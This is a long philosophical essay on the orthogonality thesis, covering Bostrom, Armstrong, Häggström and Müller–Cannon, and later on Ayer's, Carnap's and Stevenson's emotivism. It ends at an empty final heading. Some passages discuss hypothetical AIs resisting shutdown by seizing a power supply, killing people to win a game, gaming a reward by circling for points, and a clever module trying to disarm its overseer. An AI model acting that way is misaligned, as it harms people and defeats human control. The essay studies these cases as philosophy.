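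Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), agrees that every action involves a desire, but thinks that recognising a reason can produce the desire. A woman who knows that her tooth will ache next month has a reason to see a dentist now, and recognising that reason can make her want to go. Nagel thinks other people's pain gives her reasons too, because she is only one person among others who are equally real. To rule out the paperclip maximiser, he would have to add that every intelligent mind must think of itself in this way when it decides what to do, and that the resulting desires outweigh all others. The second claim is false even of humans, who often acknowledge a reason and ignore it.

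John McDowell comes closer in his papers of the late 1970s. Suppose a kind woman at a party notices a guest standing alone and goes over to talk to him. McDowell thinks that how she sees the situation is enough to explain what she does, and that someone who feels no pull to go over does not see it quite as she does. He adds that for a fully virtuous person, a moral demand silences the attractions of the buffet rather than merely outweighing them, so that they no longer count as reasons at all. An opponent of the thesis could not want a stronger claim, but it is about virtuous people, who came to see things this way through a good upbringing. The opponent would have to add that high intelligence alone gives any mind the same way of seeing.

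Bostrom's appeal to overriding desires doesn't commit him to Hume's theory, though there is also a complaint from the other side that it does. According to this complaint, we can measure the strength of a motive only against other motives, so saying that desires can override moral beliefs amounts to saying that moral beliefs motivate only weakly, and Bostrom might as well have relied on Hume openly. But Bostrom needs desires to override moral beliefs only in some possible agent. Unlike Hume, he can allow that moral belief has overwhelmed every desire in every human being who ever lived, as long as some possible mind could have a stronger desire. He does have to assume either that the motivating force of a moral belief doesn't grow without limit as understanding improves, or that the rival desire could grow to match it.

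### Two plans, counted in two ways

A utility function gives every outcome a number. A machine that maximises expected utility multiplies the number for each possible outcome of a plan by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose such a machine has two plans. Plan A will make 100 paperclips with probability 0.9 and otherwise none, and will save no lives. Plan B will certainly make 10 paperclips, and will save five lives with probability 0.8.

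| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0 |
| B | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

A machine that counts paperclips chooses Plan A by 90 to 10, while a machine that counts lives chooses Plan B by 4 to 0. The two machines have identical beliefs, including about the factory, the odds and the five people, and neither would find a mistake in the other's calculations.

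The same figures show how an overriding desire would work. Let a third machine count both things and treat each life as worth *w* paperclips:

score of Plan A = 90

score of Plan B = 10 + 4*w*

The machine chooses Plan B only if *w* is more than 20. If it values a life at 15 paperclips, saving lives counts in favour of Plan B, but the machine still chooses Plan A, as a pure paperclip maximiser would. It is not quite a paperclip maximiser, though, because if two plans made equally many paperclips, it would choose the one that saved more lives. An overriding desire therefore falls slightly short of what the orthogonality thesis requires. It lets an agent follow almost any *course of action*, but it doesn't make paperclips the agent's only final goal.

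Armstrong says the thesis is "trivially true" for machines whose utility function is a separate component. Programmers can replace that function, and the machine will plan, predict and calculate exactly as before. Critics may object that this design assumes the conclusion. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* criticizes classical decision theory for simply assuming that what an agent knows is independent of what it values.

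The thesis is only that, for more or less any goal, *some* possible agent pursues it intelligently. The complaint would be more serious if the thesis were about all minds. On Hume's theory, all agents need a desire in addition to their beliefs in order to act, but the thesis could be true if only some of them did. Someone who thinks Hume was wrong about human beings can therefore accept that a machine could work as he described.

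Armstrong notes that many possible agents, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings, have no separate utility function. An economist can summarize a shopper's choices in a utility function, but rewriting that summary will not change what the shopper buys. In agents like these, goals and abilities may come from the same process and be part of the same machinery, so Armstrong still has to show that such an agent could have a strange goal and be highly intelligent.

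### Intelligence without the motivating beliefs

Moral beliefs might motivate whoever holds them and always override other motives. Bostrom replies that an agent could have any level of intelligence and never acquire such beliefs. He allows that there may be objective moral facts that any fully *rational* agent would understand, and that anyone who fully understood them would have to act accordingly. The thesis could still be true, because an agent might predict and plan impeccably but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires.

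Bostrom uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man may lack a sensitivity to what Parfit calls "objective reason", but he need not be unintelligent. The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* objects that whether he is unintelligent depends on his goal. If he wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he would be a terrible planner, since he would keep arranging agonies for Tuesday. This is correct, but it doesn't count against the thesis, because a man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays does not have that goal.

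The case is awkward for a different reason, which is that Parfit's man does care about Tuesday's pain once he is feeling it. On Monday he might pay a surgeon to move an operation from Wednesday, when it would be mild, to Tuesday, when it will be agonising. On Tuesday, as the surgeon begins, he would pay to move it back to Wednesday, and so would have paid twice to end up where he started. A skilful enough planner would foresee this on Monday, pay in full, and make sure that nobody could cancel. So he can still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, but he has to use some of that intelligence to stop himself from acting on what he will want on Tuesday. A paperclip maximiser is a cleaner example because it wants the same thing every day.

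An opponent has to show that nobody could be highly intelligent *without* the moral beliefs. *Against Coercion* says that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are real, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values. The comparison has some force, because a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely know calculus, and it seems arbitrary to suppose that it would master one body of abstract truth and miss another. But a decent chance is less than the opponent has to show, and mathematics has a use that morality may lack. A machine built to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it got its sums wrong, but it is less obvious what it would get wrong if it had no moral beliefs.

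*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* draws a comparison with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival, not truth, so it doesn't guarantee that our beliefs are true. Many people reject that argument, and designers would presumably try to give a machine true beliefs. The essay points out that Bostrom can concede all this, because he needs only the claim that great intelligence does not *entail* true beliefs on every subject.

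The forum post offers a more direct way to close the gap. Suppose that human behaviour depends so heavily on moral truths that nobody could predict it accurately without knowing them. A machine that set out to turn the world into paperclips would meet resistance, so it would have to predict what people would do. It would learn moral truths in the process, and knowing them would stop it. The thesis might still hold for harmless goals, such as counting grains of sand, but a superintelligence could not have goals that harm people. The post allows for exceptions where the harm is too small or too remote for anyone to notice in time, or where the machine is so powerful that resistance makes no difference. It also concedes that moral knowledge might have to be more than implicit to motivate anyone.

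The weak point is the step from predicting people to sharing their moral beliefs. A visitor can predict that her hosts will refuse pork without thinking it wrong to eat pork. One could reply that this detachment is possible only in familiar cases. Predicting what a good mathematician will say about a new problem more or less requires solving it, and predicting what decent people will say about a new moral question might require working out the right answer. But a historian of law can work out how an Ottoman court would have decided a case that no court ever heard, without feeling any duty to obey the ruling. A machine might reason about human morality in the same detached way.

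A believer in universal moral internalism, the view that a moral truth must move any mind that fully grasps it, can reply that such detached reasoning isn't a full grasp. This saves the view, but if the machine can predict people perfectly well with only the detached kind of understanding, it doesn't need the kind that would move it. Dung makes a similar point about a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everybody into paperclips. A strong internalist will treat it like the uncaring professor of ethics and deny that its moral judgements are real because they don't affect its behaviour, not because it is slow to understand. Dung comments that this "is not comforting".

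### Minds unlike ours

Drawing on Kant, Christine Korsgaard argues that morality is already implicit in acting for a reason, so an agent doesn't have to discover any special moral facts. Suppose a woman wants to walk in the hills. Her desire doesn't settle whether to go. She reflects, decides to go, and so treats the walk as worth taking. Korsgaard thinks its worth comes from the woman's choice, so the woman must also value her own power to choose. Other people have the same power, and she has to value it in them too.

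If this is right, any agent that values its own ends is committed to respecting ours. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*, names Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton among the argument's critics. One difficulty is that something can confer a status without having it. A king can make a man a knight without being a knight, and a chooser might make things valuable without being valuable. Another is the step from valuing my own power of choice to valuing yours.

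Armstrong mentions a related argument. Alan Gewirth held that every agent must, to be consistent, respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and András Kornai has taken this as a starting point for the morality of AI. Even if Gewirth was right that a selfish agent is inconsistent, we would need a further argument that this inconsistency makes it worse at getting what it wants, since many people hold inconsistent views about their own importance and still achieve everyday goals.

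Korsgaard's argument also applies only to agents that reflect on their desires and ask whether to endorse them. The paperclip maximiser that Yudkowsky describes deals only with questions of fact, so it never asks this. A Kantian may reply that such a thing isn't an agent at all. *Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) proposes aligning AI within a Kantian framework even though the systems lack moral agency. If that can be done, designers will have to build the morality in, because intelligence alone won't produce it.

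Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system might contain nothing that functions as a belief or a desire, and he proposes the neutral term "optimization process" for anyone who would rather not call it a mind. Very simple systems of this kind already exist. Chess programmers have worked out tables that give the best move in every position with seven or fewer pieces. Nobody supposes that these tables believe anything about chess, but a computer that looks up its moves in one plays those positions perfectly, and a computer using a similar table of worst moves would lose just as reliably.

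However, a table that covered the whole world would be unimaginably large, and a smaller system would probably need some inner record of how things are, which would look much like a set of beliefs. An opponent of Bostrom's last suggestion can therefore say that anything good enough at prediction has beliefs, and so can acquire moral ones. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* finds it hard to imagine an AI with nothing like beliefs or desires, partly because it is unclear what would count as being like a belief or desire. The suggestion is the least secure of Bostrom's three, but he doesn't need it if an overriding desire or a lack of moral beliefs is possible.

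### Agents built to order

All this concerns the psychology of imaginary agents. Armstrong instead describes ways to build an intelligent agent with a given goal, and asks anyone who denies the thesis to say which of these methods would fail.

His first example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward. It considers every hypothesis about the world that a computer program could express, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The definition doesn't restrict where the reward comes from. The reward could come from a counter in a paperclip factory or from a hospital's survival rate, and AIXI would be equally good at getting it. Strictly speaking, AIXI in the factory would be pursuing high readings on the counter rather than paperclips.

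No computer could run AIXI, and the versions that a computer could run in principle would need absurd resources. Armstrong therefore imagines giving an agent with AIXI's powers and some goal G the job of designing a smaller agent, one that could exist in our world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. The designer is impossible, but the design need not be. Someone who says that no efficient agent could have goal G must, according to Armstrong, also accept that:

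- a designer with unlimited intelligence and time, who wanted to build such an agent, would fail;
- a human society with a million years, huge resources and every reason to try would fail too, and so would any society of aliens;
- no course of training and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce such an agent;
- a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so itself, since the society would then be an efficient agent with that goal.

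The list damages the denial less than it looks, because, as Armstrong says, the later claims all follow from the denial and merely show how strong it is. Someone who thinks perpetual motion is impossible will also agree that a million years of well-funded effort would not produce it. The last item is a stronger objection, because we already know something about what societies can do. People have put immense skill into building pyramids, and it is hard to believe that they would become incompetent if they wanted paperclips instead.

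Armstrong also describes ways to construct agents without a separate utility function. A gun to the head can make someone devote herself to almost any task without making her less able. He suggests building the gunman and the victim into one machine. A simple part checks how many paperclips there are and punishes the rest of the machine if there are too few. The rest is as intelligent as a person and wants above all to avoid punishment. Armstrong counts something as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that test the whole machine has the goal of making paperclips. The clever part might spend its time trying to disarm the simple part, but Armstrong thinks that if it were anything like a human being, it would come to adopt the goal as its own.

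For superhuman machines he relies mainly on the oracle, a question-answering system that a machine with an odd goal could consult about every possible action. Any superintelligence must be able to foresee the consequences of its possible actions. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that only agents with approved goals can have this ability, and that they would lose it if their goals changed. A determined anti-Humean could say that an oracle would learn moral truths along with everything else and refuse to answer wicked questions. She would then have to hold that nobody could build a system that simply answers what it is asked.

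Armstrong suggests that even if every superintelligence were kind, an owner might be able to trick one into making paperclips day after day. The owner could promise it something wonderful for humanity in return for one day's work on paperclips, switch it off that evening before keeping the promise, and start a fresh copy in the morning. Armstrong admits that such tricks might not work, but thinks that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that *no* trick would.

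Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis might fail for machines that people build. Large classes of goals might be impossible for any such superintelligence, or all such machines might end up with one of a few goals. People usually have the second in mind. Myers and Everett describe a similar idea in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, where they call it an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morals. Armstrong thinks the second possibility appeals to people because of the words used to describe it. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all very efficient algorithms would perform the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

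Armstrong also notes that designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to stop their machines from becoming moral. This counts heavily against the idea that all goals converge, and less heavily against the idea that machines cannot have certain goals. He claims only to have made the thesis much more likely for machines that people could actually build, not to have proved it.

Dung adds evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score that its designers choose. Systems have become very good at maximising all sorts of scores, including badly chosen ones. In a video game, for example, a program may learn to collect points by going round in circles forever instead of playing. But a system can't learn much if rewards come too rarely, and nobody knows whether *general* competence could develop from just any score. Dung says that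 someone who wants to undermine the thesis should show that an agent must have particular final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. Critics who think that intelligence and values are entangled in practice are at least attempting this. Whether an agent needs such goals is a question about learning, which Hume's theory does not answer.

### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, but think that a machine with only that kind of intelligence would not escape human control. An ordinary chess program considers nothing beyond the board. The chess program in stories about AI risk realises that it will lose if someone switches it off, so it takes over the power supply. To do this, it has to consider its situation outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that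 can do that could not also consider whether winning at chess is worth it.

They imagine a vastly improved Go program. It is supposed to think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if it is off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it apparently cannot think that it is more honourable to win by superior play, that some things matter more than Go, or that stabbing a person hurts and should therefore be avoided. They find the line between these two sets of thoughts arbitrary.

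Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could *consider* every thought on both of Müller and Cannon's lists, and that the question is which ones it would accept. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The second list includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says that if "utility" means games of Go won, this claim is false and a clever machine will reject it.

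This is a little hasty, because Müller and Cannon plainly didn't mean games of Go. But it suggests where the machine would draw the line. It would accept that stabbing hurts, which is a fact about people and might be useful to know. It would have no use for "and should therefore be avoided", unless stabbing someone would make it lose a game. That line isn't arbitrary for a machine that wants only to win, because it separates what bears on winning from what doesn't.

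Häggström also thinks that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes would. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. At that moment, its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the maximiser and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The maximiser adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

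Dung says that defenders of the thesis rely on the premise that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to a goal the machine already has. This seems to bring back Hume's theory, because it is very close to Sinhababu's claim that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one. A defender who thinks the premise is true of all reasoning needs Hume's theory, or something like it. But she can instead treat the premise as a description of one machine that somebody might build, which tests every proposed change by counting paperclips. She then has to show only that such a machine is possible and that it need not be stupid.

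Müller and Cannon consider whether Hume's theory could save the argument for danger from AI. Perhaps, "for Humean or other reasons", a machine could see that its goals were wrong and feel no motivation to change them. They say this would need its own defence, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But these last two questions are irrelevant to the paperclip maximiser, which lacks only *moral* motivation and is otherwise strongly motivated.

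The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if a machine changed its goal for that reason, paperclips could never have been its final goal. He later admitted that this answer "has a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that sort, which Lindenfors was questioning.

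### The view the thesis contradicts

Häggström says that morality would bind a superintelligence if a strong form of his argument from moral realism held. This form requires that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that any such agent that knows it will act on it, not merely have some motive to. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but does not think anyone can rule it out, and he accepts that it would defeat most of his reasoning about paperclip maximisers.

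The second condition is too weak. An agent might be able to learn the true morality but never do so, in which case the third condition wouldn't apply. To contradict the thesis, one has to hold that enough skill at prediction and planning *guarantees*, in every possible mind, both a full grasp of moral truth and a motive to follow it that overrides every other goal. One also has to hold that moral truth forbids a wide range of goals, since the words "more or less" in the thesis allow for a few exceptions.

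No part of this view contradicts the thesis by itself. Moral realism is compatible with it because a clever machine might ignore moral truths even if they exist. The claim that beliefs sometimes motivate people without the help of a desire is also compatible, because other minds might work differently. Even universal moral internalism is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom understands it, because he allows that an intelligent agent might lack whatever faculty a full grasp of morality requires.

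Yudkowsky nevertheless says that the thesis contradicts universal moral internalism outright. The difference comes from how much he includes in the thesis. On his strong form of it, a paperclip maximiser need have no blind spots. It could predict with extreme accuracy everything that people would think and say about right and wrong, and feel nothing. If that counts as fully grasping morality, then a mind could grasp morality and stay unmoved, and universal moral internalism is false. An internalist can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the machine "truly" understands. Yudkowsky allows this reply, but points out that the supposed lack of understanding would not make the machine any worse at predicting people.

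The thesis could also be false for reasons unrelated to morality. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who thinks that every AI, whatever its designers intend, will end up pursuing only its own survival. He also reports, though he isn't sure he is quoting correctly, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that powerful systems able to examine themselves might be stable with only some goals, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them. Hume's theory wouldn't rule out either possibility, because it holds that an agent needs a desire in order to act but doesn't specify which desires a very intelligent machine could keep.

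## Logical-positivist emotivism compared with the thesis

The logical positivists were the members and allies of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians who met in the 1920s and early 1930s. In a 1929 manifesto, they rejected metaphysics, meaning claims about a reality beyond all experience, and declared that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. According to *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism* (2022), Rudolf Carnap, one of the leading members, disliked the name "logical positivism" because it suggested too close a dependence on older positivists such as Auguste Comte.

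Someone who calls the orthogonality thesis positivist in this sense probably has emotivism in mind, the view that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. The best-known case for emotivism in English is chapter 6 of A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Emotivism and the thesis might seem to go together because, if there are no moral truths, a clever machine can't discover one that would lead it to stop making paperclips.

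### The verification principle

Ayer starts from the verification principle, the rule that a sentence has factual meaning only if experience could bear on its truth. Sentences that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are exempt, but they tell us nothing about the world. A factual sentence only has to be checkable in principle. In 1936 nobody could look at the far side of the moon, but people knew what sort of observation would show whether it had mountains. Nobody can say what observation would show whether "the Absolute", a favourite subject of nineteenth-century metaphysics, is capable of progress.

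The principle proved hard to state exactly. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes, reviews the attempts. If a meaningful sentence had to follow from a finite number of observations, "arsenic is poisonous" would be meaningless, because no number of poisonings proves a law about all arsenic. If observations had to be able to refute it, "there is at least one red swan" would be meaningless, because nobody can be sure of having seen every swan. Ayer's first definition therefore required only that a sentence, together with some other premises, yield a prediction about experience that those premises do not yield alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that every sentence meets this condition. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is red" together yield "this is red", which the added premise does not yield alone.

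In 1946 Ayer restricted the extra premises to observations, truths by definition and sentences that had already passed the test. The logician Alonzo Church found a way round this too. Suppose that "the cup is red", "the bell is ringing" and "the cat is asleep" report three unconnected observations, and consider this sentence:

*Either the cup is not red and the bell is ringing, or the cat is asleep and the Absolute is not lazy.*

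If we add that the cup is red, it follows that the cat is asleep, so this peculiar sentence passes the test and can serve as a premise. If we instead add that the Absolute is lazy, it follows that the bell is ringing. So "the Absolute is lazy" also passes, and a similar trick works for any sentence.

These failures do no harm to the orthogonality thesis, because neither Bostrom nor Armstrong uses the verification principle. The thesis would pass it, at least in the loose form that asks whether any observation could be relevant. If somebody built a brilliant machine that cared only about paperclips, that would be highly relevant. (Karl Popper, who was also in Vienna at the time, wanted a test of whether a theory is scientific, not of whether it has meaning.)

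### Why moral sentences fail the test

Ayer first asks whether moral words can be defined in terms of things we can observe. If "right" meant "generally approved of", a sociologist could verify that an action was right. But a person can say without contradicting himself that some generally approved actions are wrong, so the two expressions do not mean the same thing. "Right" cannot mean "approved of by me" either, since people sometimes confess to approving of bad things. It also cannot mean "producing the most happiness", because a person can say without contradiction that doing so would sometimes be wrong. Ayer does not object to inventing a language in which "good" means "pleasant", but says that it would not be our language.

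Ayer rejects the view that we know moral truths by a special kind of intuition. He argues that what seems certain to one person seems doubtful to another, and that no observation could settle the disagreement. He concludes that moral sentences are unverifiable and so, by the verification principle, state no facts.

According to Ayer, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it. The word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing. It is like writing "Stealing money!!", where the exclamation marks show disapproval. Ayer adds that moral words also arouse feelings in other people and prompt them to act. "It is your duty to tell the truth" has much of the force of an order, while "it is good to tell the truth" is hardly more than a suggestion.

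This last step does not follow from the verification principle. If moral sentences state no facts, they might still be commands, or simply confused. Ayer's view that they express feelings is a further claim about how people use them.

Expressing a feeling is different from reporting one. A man can express boredom by yawning through a speech without saying he is bored. If "tolerance is a virtue" reported the speaker's approval of tolerance, it would be true whenever the speaker approved of it. Ayer thinks the sentence reports nothing, so it is not even true "for the speaker". This separates emotivism from the common kind of moral relativism, which holds that moral claims are true relative to a person or a society.

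G. E. Moore had argued against theories of this general kind on the grounds that people plainly disagree about values. Ayer admits that, on his theory, a man who says thrift is a virtue does not contradict one who says it is a vice, but he replies that nobody really argues about values. When we try to change someone's mind about an action, he says, we argue that the person has mistaken the motive or overlooked the effects. We expect him to share our attitude once he agrees about the facts, and he usually does, because he had much the same upbringing. If he grants every fact and still disagrees, Ayer says, we call his moral sense distorted and "finally resort to mere abuse".

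Ayer was describing how human quarrels end when he discussed a person who grants every fact and remains unmoved. Such a person somewhat resembles a paperclip maximiser, but Ayer made no claim about how intelligent the person could be or how strange their aims could get, which is what the orthogonality thesis is about. The machine is a better fit for his remark that "Stealing is wrong" is sometimes a sociological statement, meaning that stealing offends the moral sense of a particular society. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could know more than anyone about what is wrong in this sense, and would find the knowledge useful whenever it needed to avoid giving offence.

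### Carnap's commands and Stevenson's persuasion

Carnap treated moral sentences as commands in *Philosophy and Logical Syntax* (1935). According to EBSCO's summary of his view, "Killing is wrong" is really the command "Do not kill", but it has the grammar of a statement, which has misled philosophers into arguing about whether it is true. Commands are neither true nor false. This reading suits advice about the future better than judgements about the past, since "Brutus was wrong to kill Caesar" can hardly be an order to Brutus.

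Carnap later spoke of wishes instead of commands. *Carnap's Noncognitivism* (2024) quotes a passage in which he says that two people could agree in all their beliefs, reason perfectly, and still differ in attitude. This claim comes close to the orthogonality thesis but is much weaker, because it would be true if two economists agreed about the effects of a tax but differed over whether to welcome them, even if neither wanted anything unusual.

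In notes published long after his death as *Value concepts (1958)*, Carnap set out how such attitudes should enter into decisions. He described a "value function" that gives each possible history of the world a number for how much a person favours it. A rational person takes the action with the highest expected value, calculated in the same way as for the machine that chose between saving lives and making paperclips. Carnap wanted a value function to cover every aspect of life, follow from general principles and vary fairly smoothly, but within those limits he left the choice to each person. The limits do not seem to exclude a function that counts paperclips and gives everything else a weight of zero.

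He was more hopeful about actual people. *Carnap's Noncognitivism* reports that he blamed the catastrophic decisions of fascists on illogical thinking, not on deliberately choosing catastrophic values, and that he sympathised with a friend's prediction that humanity would slowly come to share one system of values. He thought such agreement was empirically possible even though disagreement was logically possible. His optimism no more contradicted his theory than a belief that most clever machines will be kind contradicts the orthogonality thesis. He still gave science a role, which Damböck (2024) describes as that of a signpost in life and not a leader. It could work out what would follow from a person's values.

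The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), reached emotivism without a verification principle. He began with what people expect of the word "good". They expect to be able to disagree about what is good, that anyone who recognises something as good will become more inclined to favour it (he calls this "magnetism"), and that science alone cannot discover what is good. If "good" meant "desired by me", two people who seemed to disagree would only be describing themselves. If it meant "approved of by most people", someone could find out that a thing was good and not care, and an opinion poll could settle ethical questions.

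Stevenson concludes that people use moral sentences mainly to change attitudes, not to describe them. When a mother tells her children "we all like to be neat", she is trying to influence them rather than inform them. If she believed it, she would not need to say it. Words can influence people because they have what Stevenson calls emotive meaning, a tendency, acquired through their history, to produce feelings. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same woman, but the first will offend her more.

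This gives Stevenson a better answer to Moore than Ayer's. If one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert, they disagree even if neither has a false belief. Stevenson calls this disagreement in interest. Facts may resolve it, for instance if the music lover learns that Greta Garbo, whom he admires, is in the film. But a sympathetic man and a cold one might agree about every consequence of state support for the poor and still disagree about whether the state should provide it. No rational method is left then, though the sympathetic man may win the other over with a moving description of the sufferings of the poor. Stevenson developed the idea in *Ethics and Language* (1944). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale apparently denied him tenure because he concluded that reason may be unable to settle some moral disputes.

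Stevenson's cold man is a better model for a paperclip maximiser than Ayer's badly brought-up opponent, but even he might be swayed by an emotional appeal. The reference article *Emotive Theory of Ethics* notes that emotivists explain moral persuasion by a human susceptibility to other people's emotions. Stevenson's theory leaves open whether a machine would have that susceptibility.

### The Frege–Geach problem

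In the 1960s the British philosopher Peter Geach raised what became the standard objection to emotivism, and credited the idea behind it to the logician Gottlob Frege. Consider this inference:

1. Stealing is wrong.
2. If stealing is wrong, then paying someone else to steal is wrong.
3. So paying someone else to steal is wrong.

The inference is plainly valid. An emotivist can say that anyone who asserts the first line expresses disapproval of stealing. But someone can assert the second line without disapproving of stealing, so "stealing is wrong" does not express disapproval there. If the words mean one thing in the first line and another in the second, the inference is no better than arguing that money in a bank must be beside a river.

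Emotivists cannot dismiss this, because they too want people to reason about morals. Ayer says that once a man has certain moral principles, we can argue that to be consistent he must react to particular things in a certain way.

The main reply is that a conditional like the second line expresses an attitude to a *combination* of attitudes. In Simon Blackburn's 1984 version, someone who asserts it disapproves of the combination of disapproving of stealing and not disapproving of paying for it. A person who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third then has the combination he disapproves of. Critics answer that rejecting the third line is a mistake in logic, whereas this account shows only that the person fails by his own standards. Someone who disapproves of breaking promises and breaks one also fails by his own standards, but he has not made a mistake in logic.

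Allan Gibbard offered another reply in 1990. He paired each complete description of the facts with a complete system of norms, and counted an inference as valid if every pair that fits the premises also fits the conclusion. This recovers the logic, though critics ask why attitudes should obey it. Philosophers still argue about both replies, but the orthogonality thesis does not depend on which side wins. If Geach's objection is fatal, then moral sentences can be true or false, but a machine can still pursue paperclips by reasoning with ordinary conditionals about wire and furnaces.

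### A movement divided over ethics

Logical positivists held different views on ethics. In *Ethik und Moral im Wiener Kreis*, Siegetsleitner (2014) examines what the members of the Vienna Circle wrote about morality. She warns against assuming that they all rejected normative ethics, the study of what people ought to do, or that they all held an extreme form of the view that moral judgements are neither true nor false.

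Moritz Schlick, to whom the Circle dedicated its manifesto, is the most striking exception. In *Problems of Ethics* (1930) he said he would only prepare the way for a psychology of morals, but he went on to defend a morality, arguing that moral conduct is a sensible means to a happy life and that kind people are on average happier than egoists. Siegetsleitner reports that he considered it part of ethics to look for the right morality and justify it. If Schlick is right, a clever person who wants to be happy has good reason to be kind. That reason does not apply to a machine that does not want to be happy, so his view does not conflict with the orthogonality thesis.

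Viktor Kraft thought a value judgement has both a factual and an evaluative part, a view Siegetsleitner calls two-component cognitivism. From 1940 he tried to give morality a rational foundation by showing which rules serve ends that people have. Siegetsleitner thinks he never managed this by reason alone, because his arguments work only for people who already accept some basic norm, such as equal concern for everyone. The mathematician Karl Menger was closer to Ayer. He thought moral language does not state facts, but that once people have adopted a system of norms, they can know what it requires. He used mathematics to study how people with different norms could live together without getting in each other's way, as one might sort a boarding house into smokers, people who can't bear smoke and people who don't mind it.

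Some people who were not positivists have held views like Carnap's about moral judgements. *Carnap's Noncognitivism* traces some of his ideas to his grandfather, Friedrich Wilhelm Dörpfeld, a deeply religious educator who thought that moral judgements rest on a certain feeling and not on knowledge. The sociologist Hans Freyer, a friend of Carnap's in the early 1920s, also thought that values come from an inner voice, but he concluded that a dictator should follow his own and use propaganda to make everyone else conform. So refuting logical positivism would not by itself refute emotivism. Someone who accepts the verification principle also still has to be persuaded that moral sentences have no factual content.

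### Three claims that cannot all be true

People confuse emotivism with the Humean theory of motivation partly because of Ayer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* says that he saw himself as continuing the tradition of Locke and Hume, and *Ayer's Ethical Theory* (2010) describes his chapter on ethics as clearly influenced by Hume, "though inconsistent with Hume". Both theories also give feelings a central role. But Stevenson took Hume to be saying, in effect, that "good" means "approved of by most people". On that reading, calling something good is a claim about public opinion, which could be true or false, and no emotivist would accept that account.

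There is also an argument that leads from one theory to the other. Each of these claims seems plausible:

1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them, without help from a separate desire.
3. Beliefs never motivate anyone without help from a separate desire.

If the first two are true, some beliefs motivate people without help, and the third is false. Everyone therefore has to give something up.

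An emotivist gives up the first claim. If "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval, people who say it sincerely tend not to steal because disapproval is already a motive. Externalists, such as Peter Railton and David Brink, give up the second. They think a moral judgement is a belief like any other and moves only people who care about morality. McDowell gives up the third, because he thinks seeing a lonely guest in the right way is enough to move a kind person. Michael Smith defends the third claim with his comparison of maps and plans, but weakens the second. He thinks moral judgements reliably motivate only people who are rational, and only so far as they are, because a rational person who believes she would want something if she were fully rational tends to acquire a desire for it.

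| Position | Claim it gives up | Whether it leaves room for a brilliant paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Emotivism | 1 | Yes, if a brilliant mind can lack human moral attitudes |
| Externalism | 2 | Yes, since the machine could know what is right and not care |
| McDowell's view | 3 | Yes, unless intelligence alone ensures that a mind sees things as a virtuous person does |

The third claim is the Humean theory of motivation, so that theory is a premise in one argument for emotivism, but it does not establish emotivism by itself. If moral judgements were ordinary beliefs that moved only people who also wanted to be decent, the Humean theory could be true and emotivism would be false. The argument also requires the second claim, Stevenson's "magnetism".

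Emotivism does not establish Hume's theory either. "Stealing is wrong" might only express disapproval even if a man's belief that his tooth will ache next month moves him to ring the dentist without any separate desire. Ayer's argument from the verification principle relies on neither the second claim nor the third, so refuting Hume on motivation would remove one reason for being an emotivist but would not affect Ayer's argument.

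### Four possible worlds

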